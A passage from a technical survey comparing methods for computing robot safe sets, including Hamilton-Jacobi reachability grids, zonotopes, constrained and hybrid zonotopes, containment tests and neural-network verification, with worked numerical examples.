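A coarser grid helps only a little. With 31 points per axis, six variables need 3.6 gigabytes, but seven need 110 gigabytes. Ganai and colleagues, Akametalu, and Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues all put the practical limit at about six variables. That is enough for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, whose state consists of two positions, one angle and their rates of change, but a quadrotor moving freely in space has twelve state variables.

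Faster hardware has made small problems much quicker to solve. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) present a solver for graphics processors that solves a pursuit problem with three state variables in 8.9 milliseconds, using 51 points per axis. A problem with four variables took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51. The finer grid has about 7 times as many points but took nearly 14 times as long, partly because it also requires shorter time steps. Weekly and Bayen state that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they recommend other methods for problems with more than four.

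One such method is decomposition, which splits a system into smaller parts and solves each on its own grid. If a system with ten variables splits into two parts with four variables each and one with two, the three grids need about 137 million values in total, instead of 3.9 × 10¹⁹. Bansal and colleagues report decomposed solutions for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. The result is exact for some systems and slightly conservative for others.

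If the parts depend on each other too strongly, a designer can treat some of the shared variables as disturbances. Every state in the computed safe set is then still safe, but the set can leave out many other safe states. For the robot on the line, dropping the speed from the state and treating it as an unknown value between −6 and 6 m/s would leave no safe states, because the disturbance could drive the robot into the obstacle from any position.

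Neural networks can replace the grid for much larger systems, but they lose the assurance that refining the grid leads to the true solution.

### A comparison with hybrid zonotopes

Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues compared HJ reachability with hybrid zonotopes, which can describe finite unions of convex shapes without a grid. They tested both methods on a vehicle that could accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s² on a straight lane. Its position had to stay between −50 and 50 metres for 40 seconds, at speeds of up to 10 m/s. The HJ solver took 0.24 seconds on a grid of 91 × 91 points. The hybrid zonotope method took less than 0.03 seconds and produced a set with 559 continuous generators and 478 equality constraints.

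This system is linear, and both its position range and its set of commands are convex, so the safe set is convex too, and an ordinary polygon could describe it closely. The comparison therefore does not test the methods on non-convex sets, which are the reason to use either one. The test also used only two state variables, where a grid needs the least computation, so it does not show how the two methods would compare on larger systems.

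The hybrid zonotope is faster to compute but takes more storage when written out in full. Its 478 constraints on 559 generators take up about 267,000 numbers, many of them probably 0, compared with 8,281 for the grid. Checking a state against the grid only requires looking up a few values, whereas checking it against the hybrid zonotope requires solving an optimisation problem.

The two methods did not solve quite the same problem either. The HJ solver let the control change at any time, while the hybrid zonotope method held it constant for half a second at a time. Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues report that the two sets looked similar but do not measure the error in either set. They could have, because the exact set is easy to calculate here. A vehicle moving at speed v must be at least v²/2 metres from the limit it is approaching.

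They also used HJ reachability for a car that overtakes a slower one. The state variables are the car's position along and across the road, its heading and its speed. The car has to avoid the space around the slower vehicle, so the set of permitted states is not convex. The computation took 7.18 seconds on a grid of 201 × 11 × 13 × 31 points, or about 891,000. A grid with 91 points on every axis would have had 77 times as many. Their version of the hybrid zonotope method handles only linear systems, so they did not run it on this task, and the only clearly non-convex test did not compare HJ reachability with another method.

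### Errors between the grid points

As the grid and time steps become finer, the computed solution converges to the true V. But on any particular grid, the computed values can be too high or too low, so the computed safe set is not guaranteed to be an inner approximation.

For the robot on the level floor, V at −20 m is −7 at 4 m/s and 3 at 6 m/s. If these are neighbouring grid points, interpolation gives −2 at 5 m/s, while the true value is −2.5. This error is harmless because the computed value is too high, which makes the layer slightly too cautious.

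A thin obstacle can cause the opposite error. Suppose a pole occupies the positions from −0.1 to 0.1 m, and the nearest grid points are at −0.5 and 0.5 m. At both points h is −0.4, so interpolation also gives −0.4 at the centre of the pole. The computation misses the pole, and the layer would let the robot drive into it. On the 91 × 91 grid from the comparison, neighbouring positions are 2.2 metres apart, so the computation could miss even a fairly wide obstacle between them.

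The solver's settings also affect the computed set. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with an established program on the same grids. In a problem with three state variables, the unsafe sets differed by 4 of about 11,200 grid cells. In one with four variables, their solver's unsafe set was more than 7% smaller. Most of the gap came from how each program extends the values beyond the edge of the grid and how much it smooths them. When both programs used the same settings, the gap fell to between 0.3% and 0.6%.

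Two programs may make the same error, so their agreement does not show how close either is to the true set. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain, since rounding can change the classification there. Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues call their HJ result an under-approximation of the safe set, but they give no bound on the grid error to support this. To rely on the computed set, a designer needs such a bound and must require V to be below 0 by at least that amount.

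### When the obstacles or disturbances change

If a robot discovers a new obstacle, or the wind becomes stronger than the designer assumed, the old V may mark states as safe even though the robot will now crash from them.

The obvious remedy is to recompute V. Fisac and colleagues did this during flight, after measuring the real disturbances for 10 seconds. The computation took about 2 seconds for two state variables, during which the quadrotor kept using the old safe set. The solver by Weekly and Bayen would now be fast enough to recompute a problem of this size many times per second, since it solved their three-variable problem in 29 milliseconds even on a small computer built for robots. But their demonstration with changing wind involved sending simulated drones to wildfires, and they leave testing the solver as a safety layer to future work.

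A warm start can shorten the computation by starting from the previous solution instead of from h. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) is part of this work. Whether the layer can use the intermediate results depends on what has changed. In the earlier system x⁺ = 2x + u + d, the true safe set is [−0.6, 0.6] if the disturbance can reach 0.4, and [−0.8, 0.8] if it can reach only 0.2. If the bound falls from 0.4 to 0.2, a warm start raises the limit from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.75 and so on, and every one of these sets is safe to use. If the bound rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the limit shrinks from 0.8 to 0.7, 0.65 and so on, but these sets are all still too large, so the layer has to either add a margin or wait for the values to settle.

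Another approach is to compute a safety margin that does not depend on the obstacles. Bansal and colleagues describe FaSTrack, in which a planner with a simple model quickly finds a path, and HJ reachability determines beforehand how far the real vehicle can stray from any such path. The planner then keeps at least that distance from every obstacle it discovers. They demonstrate the method on a quadrotor model with ten state variables that follows a path in three-dimensional space. The added distance makes the method conservative, so the planner may rule out a narrow gap that the vehicle could pass through.

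No method helps if the robot detects an obstacle too late to avoid it. If a robot needs 18 metres to stop, first detects an obstacle 10 metres ahead and cannot swerve, it is already outside the new safe set, however quickly the computer recomputes that set. To prevent such cases, the designer has to include the robot's limited view in the constraints from the start, for example by treating everything beyond sensor range as an obstacle.

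## Approximating the safe set with one zonotope or polytope

Set-based methods store a description of the set's shape rather than a value for every grid point, and this description can be short even with dozens of state variables. The descriptions that need the least computation can represent only convex sets. Safety layers commonly use one of these, the zonotope.

### A centre and a list of vectors

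A zonotope contains every point that one can reach from a centre c by adding limited multiples of some fixed vectors g₁, …, g_m, called generators:

Z = {c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξ_m g_m : every ξᵢ lies between −1 and 1}.

The multiples ξᵢ are called factors. If the generators are the columns of a matrix G, the definition becomes Z = {c + Gξ : ‖ξ‖∞ ≤ 1}, abbreviated ⟨c, G⟩. In the plane, two generators make a parallelogram and three make a hexagon, unless some of them are parallel.

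Every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre. In the plane, every convex polygon with this symmetry is a zonotope. In three dimensions, each face must also be symmetric about its own centre, so an octahedron, which has triangular faces, is not a zonotope.

A zonotope with 50 generators in 10 dimensions can be described by 510 numbers, 10 for the centre and 500 for the generators. A list of its flat faces could have up to about 5 billion entries. Kulmburg and Althoff's *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* gives the maximum number of these faces for m generators in n dimensions as twice the number of ways to choose n − 1 of the m generators.

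Reachability analysis relies mainly on two operations, and both are simple for zonotopes:

- A linear map R multiplies the centre and the generators, which gives ⟨Rc, RG⟩.
- The Minkowski sum of two sets, written ⊕, contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For zonotopes, one adds the centres and joins the lists of generators: ⟨c₁ + c₂, [G₁ G₂]⟩.

Suppose the robot on a line with an obstacle at |x| ≤ 5 m has a position within 1 m of −20 m and a speed within 0.5 m/s of 4 m/s. The zonotope of its possible states then has centre (−20, 4) and generators (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Coasting for one second adds the speed to the position, which moves the centre to (−16, 4) and turns the generators into (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). A constant acceleration of up to 1 m/s² in either direction adds the generator (0.5, 1), and a slope that contributes up to 0.2 m/s² adds (0.1, 0.2).

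To find the furthest position the robot can reach, the layer adds the absolute values of the generators' first entries to the centre: −16 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = −13.9 m. The whole set is still clear of the obstacle. The same method works in any direction, so checking a zonotope against a flat wall takes almost no time.

The number of generators grows at every step, so programs reduce it by replacing the zonotope with a simpler one. The simpler zonotope must contain the original when it represents a forward reachable set, but must lie inside the original when it represents a safe set, which is harder to ensure. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) finds a simpler zonotope inside the original using the containment test described below.

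### Intersections, unions and complements

The intersection of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope. For example, cutting one corner off a square leaves a pentagon, which has no centre of symmetry, while every zonotope has one. This is a serious limitation because computing a safe set requires an intersection with the constraint set at every step.

Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained zonotopes*, closed it by adding linear equations on the factors:

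Z = {c + Gξ : ‖ξ‖∞ ≤ 1, Aξ = b}.

For example, the square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1 has the factors ξ₁ = x and ξ₂ = y. Adding a third factor with a zero generator and the equation ξ₁ + ξ₂ + 1.5ξ₃ = −0.5 keeps only the points with x + y ≤ 1. As ξ₃ runs from −1 to 1, x + y runs from 1 down to −2, its minimum on the square, so the equation removes exactly the corner where x + y > 1.

Scott and colleagues prove that constrained zonotopes are the same sets as bounded convex polytopes. Their new description of these sets keeps linear maps and Minkowski sums easy to compute and makes intersections easy too, but it also grows faster. For example, intersecting two ordinary zonotopes with 50 generators each in 10 dimensions gives a constrained zonotope with 100 generators and 10 equations. Even checking whether such a set is empty requires solving a linear program.

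Constrained zonotopes are convex and bounded, so one of them cannot represent every union or complement. The free space on the two sides of a pillar in a corridor is non-convex, and the complement of a bounded set is unbounded. An HJ solver can get the safe set from the unsafe set by changing the sign of the value function, but a program that uses constrained zonotopes has to construct the safe set directly.

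A list of constrained zonotopes is still useful for representing obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* describes the unsafe region this way because its safety layer can check the forward reachable set against one obstacle at a time.

### Stepping backwards against a disturbance

For the linear system x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Ed with constraint set X, input set U and disturbance set D, set operations give the predecessor set of S as

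Pre(S) = X ∩ {x : Ax ∈ (S ⊖ ED) ⊕ (−BU)}.

The symbol ⊖ stands for the Minkowski difference:

S ⊖ W = {z : z + w ∈ S for all w ∈ W}.

It shrinks S until no disturbance can push a point in the smaller set out of S. Adding −BU then gives every point that some input can move into the smaller set.

The condition must hold for all disturbances, not just for one. In the earlier system x⁺ = 2x + u + d, with |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 0.2, let S = [−0.8, 0.8], the maximal safe set. The difference is [−0.6, 0.6], adding the inputs gives [−1.6, 1.6], and dividing by 2 gives S again, as it should. If the condition only had to hold for some disturbance, S would be enlarged to [−1, 1] instead of shrunk. Adding the inputs and dividing by 2 would then give [−1, 1], which includes the unsafe state 0.95.

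In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, a study of drone flight, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) write the definition with "there exists". This is probably a misprint, since their definition of the predecessor set correctly requires one input to work for every disturbance. Implementing the printed formula would produce a safe set that is too large.

The order of the operations matters too. Adding the inputs before subtracting the disturbance would describe a controller that has access to the disturbance's value before it acts. If S is only [−0.1, 0.1], the correct formula gives an empty set, because a disturbance of 0.2 can always push the state out of S. The reversed order gives [−0.45, 0.45].

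No description of polytopes makes both the Minkowski sum and the Minkowski difference easy to compute. If a polytope is described by its faces, computing the difference only requires moving each face inwards by the furthest distance the disturbance can push towards that face, but computing the sum can take exponential time. Scott and colleagues report that computations with general polytopes become very demanding and numerically unstable above about five dimensions. For constrained zonotopes, the sum is easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can produce the exact difference unless P = NP.

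Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2024), in *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes*, therefore compute an inner approximation. For a disturbance set that is itself a zonotope, it works as follows:

1. Write each generator of the disturbance as a combination of the generators of S, in a way that leaves the equations on the factors satisfied.
2. For each factor of S, add up the sizes of its coefficients. The total is the share of that factor's range that the disturbance can use up.
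3. Shrink the range of each factor by its share.

If S is the square with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the disturbance has the single generator (0.2, 0.1), the first factor shrinks to 0.8 of its range and the second to 0.9. The result, |x| ≤ 0.8 and |y| ≤ 0.9, is exact in this case. The coefficients come from a least-squares formula, so the method needs no optimisation solver.

Vinod and colleagues used this method to approximate the set of states from which a system with 100 state variables can obey its constraints for 20 steps and end in a target set. The computation took less than 15 seconds on a standard computer. A grid over 100 state variables would be too large to store. The result guarantees safety beyond the 20 steps only if the target set is robustly control invariant and lies in the constraint set.

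### Checking whether one zonotope lies in another

A safety layer also has to check that every state the system might reach next is in the safe set. If the reachable set and the safe set are both zonotopes, it must determine whether the safe set contains the reachable set.

A linear program can check whether the outer set contains a single point, but checking whether it contains a whole zonotope is harder. Since the outer set is convex, checking the corners of the inner zonotope is enough, but with 50 generators there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) sign combinations that could give a corner. Kulmburg and Althoff proved that deciding containment is co-NP-complete. One point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer set quickly disproves containment, but no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the problem of finding the largest cube that fits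 into a zonotope, which they show is NP-hard. Because a cube is a zonotope, a fast containment test would also solve that problem quickly.

In practice, most programs can use a test from Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*. The inner zonotope ⟨x, X⟩ lies in the outer one ⟨y, Y⟩ if there are a matrix Γ and a vector β with

X = YΓ, y − x = Yβ, and the absolute values of the entries in each row of [Γ β] sum to at most 1.

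Any point x + Xξ of the inner set equals y + Y(Γξ − β). The condition on the rows keeps every entry of Γξ − β between −1 and 1, so the point lies in the outer set. Finding Γ and β is a linear program.

The test requires a single linear rule that converts the inner factors into outer ones for every point. Containment allows the outer factors to be chosen separately for each point, so the test can fail even when containment holds. The test is sufficient but not necessary, although Kulmburg and Althoff state the reverse. A safety layer can rely on a positive result, but a negative result may lead it to reject a safe action.

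Sadraddini and Tedrake generated more than 10,000 random zonotopes in 3 to 10 dimensions and measured how much more than necessary the inner set had to shrink before the test accepted it. The loss was below 1% in nearly 98% of cases and never exceeded 10%. In one three-dimensional example, the inner set was already contained, but the test accepted it only after it had shrunk by 0.85%. They expect larger losses in higher dimensions, where they could not compute the exact answer for comparison.

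Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, proved that if the inner set has m generators and the centres coincide, the test overestimates the necessary scaling by a factor of at most √m. With 25 generators, the bound is a factor of 5, far more than the error in the random trials. They also proved that the test is exact if the outer set is a parallelotope, which has as many generators as dimensions, all independent. A designer can therefore get an exact test by accepting a cruder safe set.

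*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer algorithm that reduces the worst-case factor to the order of √(d/log d) in d dimensions, regardless of the number of generators. But the algorithm samples points at random and has a small chance of wrongly reporting containment, which is the dangerous kind of error. The random methods in *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems* (Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff) also confirm containment only with a certain probability.

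The linear test also lets an optimiser search for an action and check its safety at the same time, because the centre and generators of the inner set can be unknowns in the linear program.

### Zonotopes that the system never has to leave

A zonotope is most useful as a safe set if it is robustly control invariant. One way to find such a zonotope is to let the input depend on the same factors as the state. If x = c + Gξ, choose u = p + Qξ, with a vector p and a matrix Q still to be found. For a disturbance set ⟨0, G_D⟩, the next states then form the zonotope

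⟨Ac + Bp, [AG + BQ, EG_D]⟩.

If this zonotope lies in ⟨c, G⟩, the inputs ⟨p, Q⟩ lie in U, and ⟨c, G⟩ lies in X, then ⟨c, G⟩ is robustly control invariant. When the generators G are fixed and U and X have known flat faces, the linear test reduces these three conditions to one linear program. Choosing G as well introduces products of unknowns, which makes the problem harder.

In the system x⁺ = 2x + u + d, points in the zonotope [−r, r] can be written as x = rξ with |ξ| ≤ 1. With u = −ξ, the next state is (2r − 1)ξ + d, which stays in the interval if |2r − 1| + 0.2 ≤ r. This holds for every r from 0.4 to 0.8, so the method finds the maximal safe set here, [−0.8, 0.8]. In general, a single symmetric set with a linear input rule covers only part of the maximal safe set.

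*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) uses robust control invariant sets in a safety layer that works during training. The set of next states is modelled as Ma + c plus a noise zonotope, where a is the action. The action moves only the centre of this set, so the containment test adds only linear constraints on the action.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* scales the invariant zonotope by a number γ, which only changes the bounds on its factors. For a zonotope centred at the origin, the smallest γ for which the scaled copy contains the state shows how close the state is to the boundary, much as V does in HJ reachability.

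Most machines are nonlinear, so to apply the same methods, a designer linearly approximates the equations of motion and treats the error as an extra disturbance. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) encloses this error in a zonotope, and a Minkowski sum can combine it with the other uncertainties.

The error bound must hold wherever the layer uses the approximation, and it grows quickly with the size of that region. For a car driving at 5 m/s, the linear model for small headings assumes a forward speed of 5 m/s. If the heading varies by up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the assumed speed is wrong by at most 0.1 m/s, but at 0.4 radians the error reaches 0.39 m/s.

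This makes the choice of region circular. Adding a cubic term to the earlier system gives x⁺ = 2x + 0.5x³ + u + d. On the region |x| ≤ 0.8, the cubic term is at most 0.256 in magnitude, so the total disturbance is at most 0.456 and the largest invariant interval is [−0.544, 0.544]. On the smaller region |x| ≤ 0.65, the term is at most 0.137, and the whole region is invariant. The exact limit is about 0.658. Starting with too large a region therefore gives too small a safe set, though both sets are safe to use.

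### What one convex set costs on a line

For the robot on a line with a level floor, the best convex safe set is one of the two pieces found earlier, so it keeps 504 of the 1,008 units of safe area. The numbers below are for the piece to the left of the obstacle, within the same window of |x| ≤ 50 m and |v| ≤ 6 m/s.

An axis-aligned box is the simplest zonotope. If it allows speeds up to w towards the obstacle, its right edge must be at least w²/2 metres from the obstacle, so its area is

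(45 − w²/2)(6 + w).

The box's area is largest at w = √34 − 2, or about 3.83 m/s. The best box covers positions from −50 to −12.34 m and speeds from −6 to 3.83 m/s, with an area of about 370. It leaves out the safe state at −20 m and 4 m/s.

The box is also not control invariant. At −12.34 m and 3.83 m/s, full braking stops the robot exactly at the obstacle's edge, so the state is safe. But whatever the robot does, it moves to the right and leaves the box at once. To use the box as a safe set, the layer therefore also needs a recovery plan that brakes fully, stops the robot, and drives it back into the box.

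Slanted sides remove the need for the plan. For example, the hexagon with centre (−27.5, 0) and generators (4.5, 0), (0, 3) and (−18, 3) contains exactly the states with |v| ≤ 6 in which both x and x + 6v lie between −50 and −5. On the slanted side facing the obstacle, full braking changes x + 6v at a rate of v − 6, which is never positive, so the robot can always stay inside. The hexagon has an area of 324.

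More generators would improve the approximation only up to a point, because a zonotope is symmetric. If it keeps the robot from hitting the obstacle at −5 m, it also keeps the robot from passing −50 m, where there is nothing to hit. The largest symmetric safe set in this piece is the safe set for a robot between two walls at these positions, and its area is 468.

| Safe set | Area | Needs a separate recovery plan |
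|---|---|---|
| All safe states | 1,008 | No |
| Best convex set | 504 | No |
| Best zonotope, with unlimited generators | 468 | No |
| Best axis-aligned box | 370 | Yes |
| Hexagon with three generators | 324 | No |

The approximation loses 36 units here because it must be symmetric and 504 because it must be convex. Constrained zonotopes can recover nearly all of the 36, since they need not be symmetric, but none of the 504, since they are still convex.

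### Choosing a convex set for the current state

Because the robot is in only one place at a time, the layer could keep several convex safe sets and use whichever one contains the current state. On the line, this avoids the entire loss from using a single set, because the robot can never cross from one piece to the other.

In the plane, the robot may need to switch between sets. If each set is robustly control invariant, the layer can switch safely whenever the state lies in both. A slow robot to the left of the pillar can drive up past the pillar's top edge, switch to the set for the upper region, and pass above the pillar. The layer therefore does not cut the robot off from any part of the floor.

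It does rule out fast manoeuvres, such as the earlier swerve past the pillar from x = −15 and y = 4 at 6 m/s, because neither set contains the starting state.

The method of Vinod and colleagues can recover this state because it allows different constraints at each time step. A designer can require the robot to be in the left region for the first 1.5 seconds and in the upper region from then on. After 1.5 seconds of full upward acceleration, the robot is at x = −6 and y = 5.125, which lies in both regions. Every set in the backward computation stays convex, and the set for the initial time contains the swerving state.

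But something has to choose the timetable. With four regions and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ (about 10¹²) possible timetables, although most make no sense. Choosing a convex set for the current state therefore works well if the robot cannot change regions, if it moves slowly enough to pass through the overlaps, or if a planner has already picked a route. Otherwise, the layer still has to solve the non-convex problem when it chooses the set.

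### Why no short description fits every set

A counting argument shows that no family of shapes can represent sets in general with both the flexibility of a grid and the compactness of a zonotope.

A unit cube in n dimensions can be divided into (1/ε)ⁿ cells of side ε. Each selection of cells gives a set of midpoints, so there are 2 to the power of (1/ε)ⁿ such sets. Any two of these sets differ in at least one midpoint, which is at least ε away from all the others, so the sets are different at this resolution. To distinguish all these sets, a description needs at least (1/ε)ⁿ bits for some of them. For n = 6 and ε = 0.01, that is 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes.

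The argument applies to every kind of description, including a neural network's weights, but not to every individual set. A box in n dimensions takes only 2n numbers to describe, and a few boxes together still have a short description even when their union is not convex. Methods that use unions or curved sets depend on the safe set having this kind of simple structure.

Convex sets need far fewer bits. E. M. Bronshtein proved in 1976 that the number required grows like (1/ε)^((n−1)/2), up to a constant factor that depends on n. Ignoring that constant, this is about 10⁵ instead of 10¹² for n = 6 and ε = 0.01.

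The growth is still exponential, though, and for a quadrotor with twelve state variables the same formula gives 10¹¹. Eisenbrand and colleagues cite a related result for polytopes with a polynomial number of corners. For some convex sets in d dimensions, even the best such polytope inside the set must be enlarged by a factor of order d/log d to cover the set. Convexity alone therefore does not make a safe set easy to describe. The zonotope with 510 numbers is small because its designer limited it to 50 generators, and it leaves out any safe states that do not fit this shape, even if the true safe set is convex.

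## Describing non-convex sets without a grid

Hybrid zonotopes describe non-convex sets made of flat-sided pieces, and polynomial zonotopes describe curved ones. Both representations can stay small over many time steps, but checking whether such a set contains a state or intersects an obstacle can take far more computation than it does for a convex set.

### Unions of convex sets

Suppose a point robot moves through a 10 × 10 metre room with a 2 × 2 metre pillar at its centre, which leaves 96 square metres of free floor. Any convex set that avoids the pillar lies on one side of a straight line that touches the pillar. The largest such set is a 4 × 10 metre strip, bounded by a line along one face of the pillar, and it covers 40 of the 96 square metres. Turning the line around a corner of the pillar shrinks the set, to 32 square metres at 45 degrees.

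Four such strips, one on each side of the pillar, cover the whole free floor. Their areas add up to 160 square metres because the strips overlap in the four corners of the room, each 4 × 4 metres, which are therefore counted twice.

Storing four rectangles is easy, but choosing one for each of 10 time steps gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. If the robot is too slow to cross from one rectangle to the opposite one in a single step, there are still 4 × 3⁹ = 78,732 sequences over 10 steps and about 4.6 billion over 20.

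A program can shorten the list by replacing several sets with their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* gives a formula for the hull of two zonotopes with g₁ and g₂ generators, which has 3(g₁ + g₂) + 1 generators and 2(g₁ + g₂) equations. The hull of the left and right strips has 13 generators and 8 equations, and it covers the whole room, including the pillar. It therefore cannot serve as a safe set. If it were used as a forward reachable set, the layer would report a collision for a robot that can pass the pillar on either side.

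### Adding factors that are either −1 or 1

Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, describe all the pieces at once by adding binary factors δ to a constrained zonotope:

Z = {c + Gξ + Hδ : ‖ξ‖∞ ≤ 1, every δᵢ is −1 or 1, Aξ + Bδ = b}.

For a fixed δ, this is a constrained zonotope with centre c + Hδ and equations Aξ = b − Bδ. A hybrid zonotope with n binary factors can therefore describe up to 2ⁿ convex pieces. Conversely, every finite union of constrained zonotopes is a hybrid zonotope. A hybrid zonotope with no binary factors is an ordinary constrained zonotope. The toolbox *zonoLAB* (2023) supports hybrid, constrained and plain zonotopes.

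With the origin at the centre of the room, the left and right strips need one binary factor and no equality constraints, and are given by x = 3δ + 2ξ₁ and y = 5ξ₂. x runs from −5 to −1 when δ = −1 and from 1 to 5 when δ = 1.

One can describe all four strips by giving each its own binary factor as a switch and requiring exactly one switch to be on. *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026) gives a formula for unions of zonotopes that stores each distinct generator only once, which helps most when many zonotopes share generators, as the cells of a grid do. The four strips have only four distinct generators. Each generator needs one extra continuous factor and one equation to turn it off when no strip that uses it is on, and the switches need one more equation. The whole free floor therefore takes 8 continuous factors, 4 binary factors and 5 equations.

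Suppose the robot can move up to 1 metre along each axis per time step, and its path between steps is ignored. A program computes the next forward reachable set by adding the possible movements to the current set, which takes 2 generators, and intersecting the result with the free floor. The intersection adds the free floor's factors and equations, plus 2 equations that make the coordinates agree. Ten steps add 100 continuous factors, 40 binary factors and 70 equations, whereas a list with one convex set per sequence of strips could have 78,732 entries.

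Bird and colleagues prove that this linear growth holds for every mixed logical dynamical system, a linear model that can include on/off variables, such as the choice of gear. The formula gives the exact forward reachable set as long as the system stays within the region the designer modeled. If it can leave that region, the computed set may be too small, and the layer could miss a collision.

### Disturbances and complements

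To find a robust safe set, a program can compute the Minkowski difference S ⊖ W by taking the complement of S, adding −W, and taking the complement of the result. Within a bounded region, the complement of a hybrid zonotope is also a hybrid zonotope, up to boundary points.

But the description of the complement can be much larger. In *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, Chung and Kousik (2025) start from a union of two convex regions in the plane, described with 9 continuous factors, 1 binary factor and 5 equations. Its complement within a large square has 84 continuous factors, 22 binary factors and 60 equations.

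A point is outside a union only if it is outside every piece, so the simplest way to build the complement is to intersect the complements of all the pieces. The number of pieces can double with every binary factor, so if a program takes complements this way at every backward step, the set's description no longer grows linearly. The compactness of hybrid zonotopes therefore helps much more with forward reachable sets, or with safe sets of systems without disturbances, than with robust safe sets.

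### What it takes to check a hybrid zonotope

Checking whether a hybrid zonotope contains a given state, or whether it is empty, requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some unknowns can take only two values. Deciding whether such a program has a solution is NP-complete.

Solvers usually start by letting the binary factors take any value between −1 and 1. If this relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver sets one binary factor to −1 and then to 1, and repeats the process for each case. In the worst case it must check every combination, and 40 binary factors have about 10¹² of them. The rule that only one switch per step can be on excludes most of these combinations early.

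How much branching a problem needs depends on how closely the relaxed set fits the original. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) gives a way to form unions whose relaxed set is the convex hull, the smallest possible. Intersections can destroy this property. For example, intersecting the union of the left and right strips with a small square inside the pillar gives an empty set, but the relaxed union fills the whole room, so the relaxed intersection is not empty. The solver has to branch to show that the true intersection is empty. Reachability computations with obstacles contain such an intersection at every step.

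Bird and colleagues reduce the work by using a tree to store the combinations of binary factors that give non-empty pieces, so the next step only has to extend those combinations. In the room, only 4 of the 16 combinations of the first four binary factors give non-empty pieces. The tree can still grow exponentially if many pieces are non-empty.

### Training a neural network to avoid an unsafe set

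Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The graph of this function has two straight parts, so one binary factor can select between them. If the inputs to such a network form a hybrid zonotope, the possible outputs do too. Each neuron adds 4 continuous factors, 1 binary factor and 3 equations.

Chung and Kousik use this to train a network until none of its outputs can be in an unsafe set. They calculate the smallest scale at which the input set produces an unsafe output. If this scale is greater than 1, the original input set is safe. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the scale. Because the exact scale gives no useful gradient, they train with a relaxed linear program and run an exact mixed-integer check every five iterations.

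They compared the time needed to make a network safe with that of an earlier method based on constrained zonotopes:

| Neurons | Earlier method | Chung and Kousik |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 20 | 1,598 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 30 | timed out | 0.11 seconds |
| 60 | – | 2.8 seconds |
| 120 | – | 11.0 seconds |
| 240 | – | 47.9 seconds |

The exact check took 0.3 seconds for 240 neurons in one layer and 1.4 seconds for 240 neurons in three layers, despite its exponential worst case. Nearly all the training time for the largest single-layer network was spent calculating gradients. However, each figure comes from a single run, and both the input set and the unsafe set were squares because the earlier method cannot handle non-convex sets.

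The tests with non-convex sets used smaller networks. In one, a controller with 3 hidden neurons learned to keep a system with two state variables inside the union of two convex regions mentioned above. Training took 625 iterations and 12.6 seconds, but it failed with some other settings. In the other, a controller with 20 hidden neurons learned in 13.7 seconds to park a simulated drifting car between obstacles. A second network modeled the car, and Chung and Kousik estimated this model's error from samples, so the guarantee fails if the samples missed a larger error.

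The method also needs a suitable safe set as input. Chung and Kousik built theirs from two convex regions already known to be control invariant, so they solved the problem of fitting a controller to a non-convex safe set, but not the problem of finding the set.

### How simplification makes the layer more conservative

A hybrid zonotope can become much more complicated than the shape it describes, because every operation adds factors. In the lane test by Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues, for example, a convex set ended up with 559 continuous generators. A program can remove redundant equations and binary factors without changing the set, but any further reduction changes it.

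In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute the reachable sets of a system in which one recurrent network models the machine and another controls it. A recurrent network keeps an internal memory from one time step to the next. Their method lets the designer choose how much accuracy to give up. A neuron needs a binary factor only if its input can take either sign.

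If there are too many such neurons, the program replaces some of their bent graphs with the triangles that enclose them. It keeps the graphs with the largest triangles exact, since replacing these would probably add the most error. For example, the triangle has an area of 1.5 if a neuron's input lies between −1 and 3, but 0.15 if the input lies between −0.1 and 3, so the program would replace the second graph first.

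Zhang and Xu tested this on two connected carts with four state variables, using networks with 4 and 8 memory units. At the fifth time step, 9 neurons needed binary factors, which allows up to 512 combinations. Limiting the number of binary factors to 2 reduces the maximum to 4. This makes the description easier to check but no shorter, because each replaced binary factor becomes a continuous one. It also enlarges the forward reachable set, which can make a layer reject safe actions. The guarantee covers only the network's model of the carts, and the backward reachable sets describe what happens under this controller, not the best possible one.

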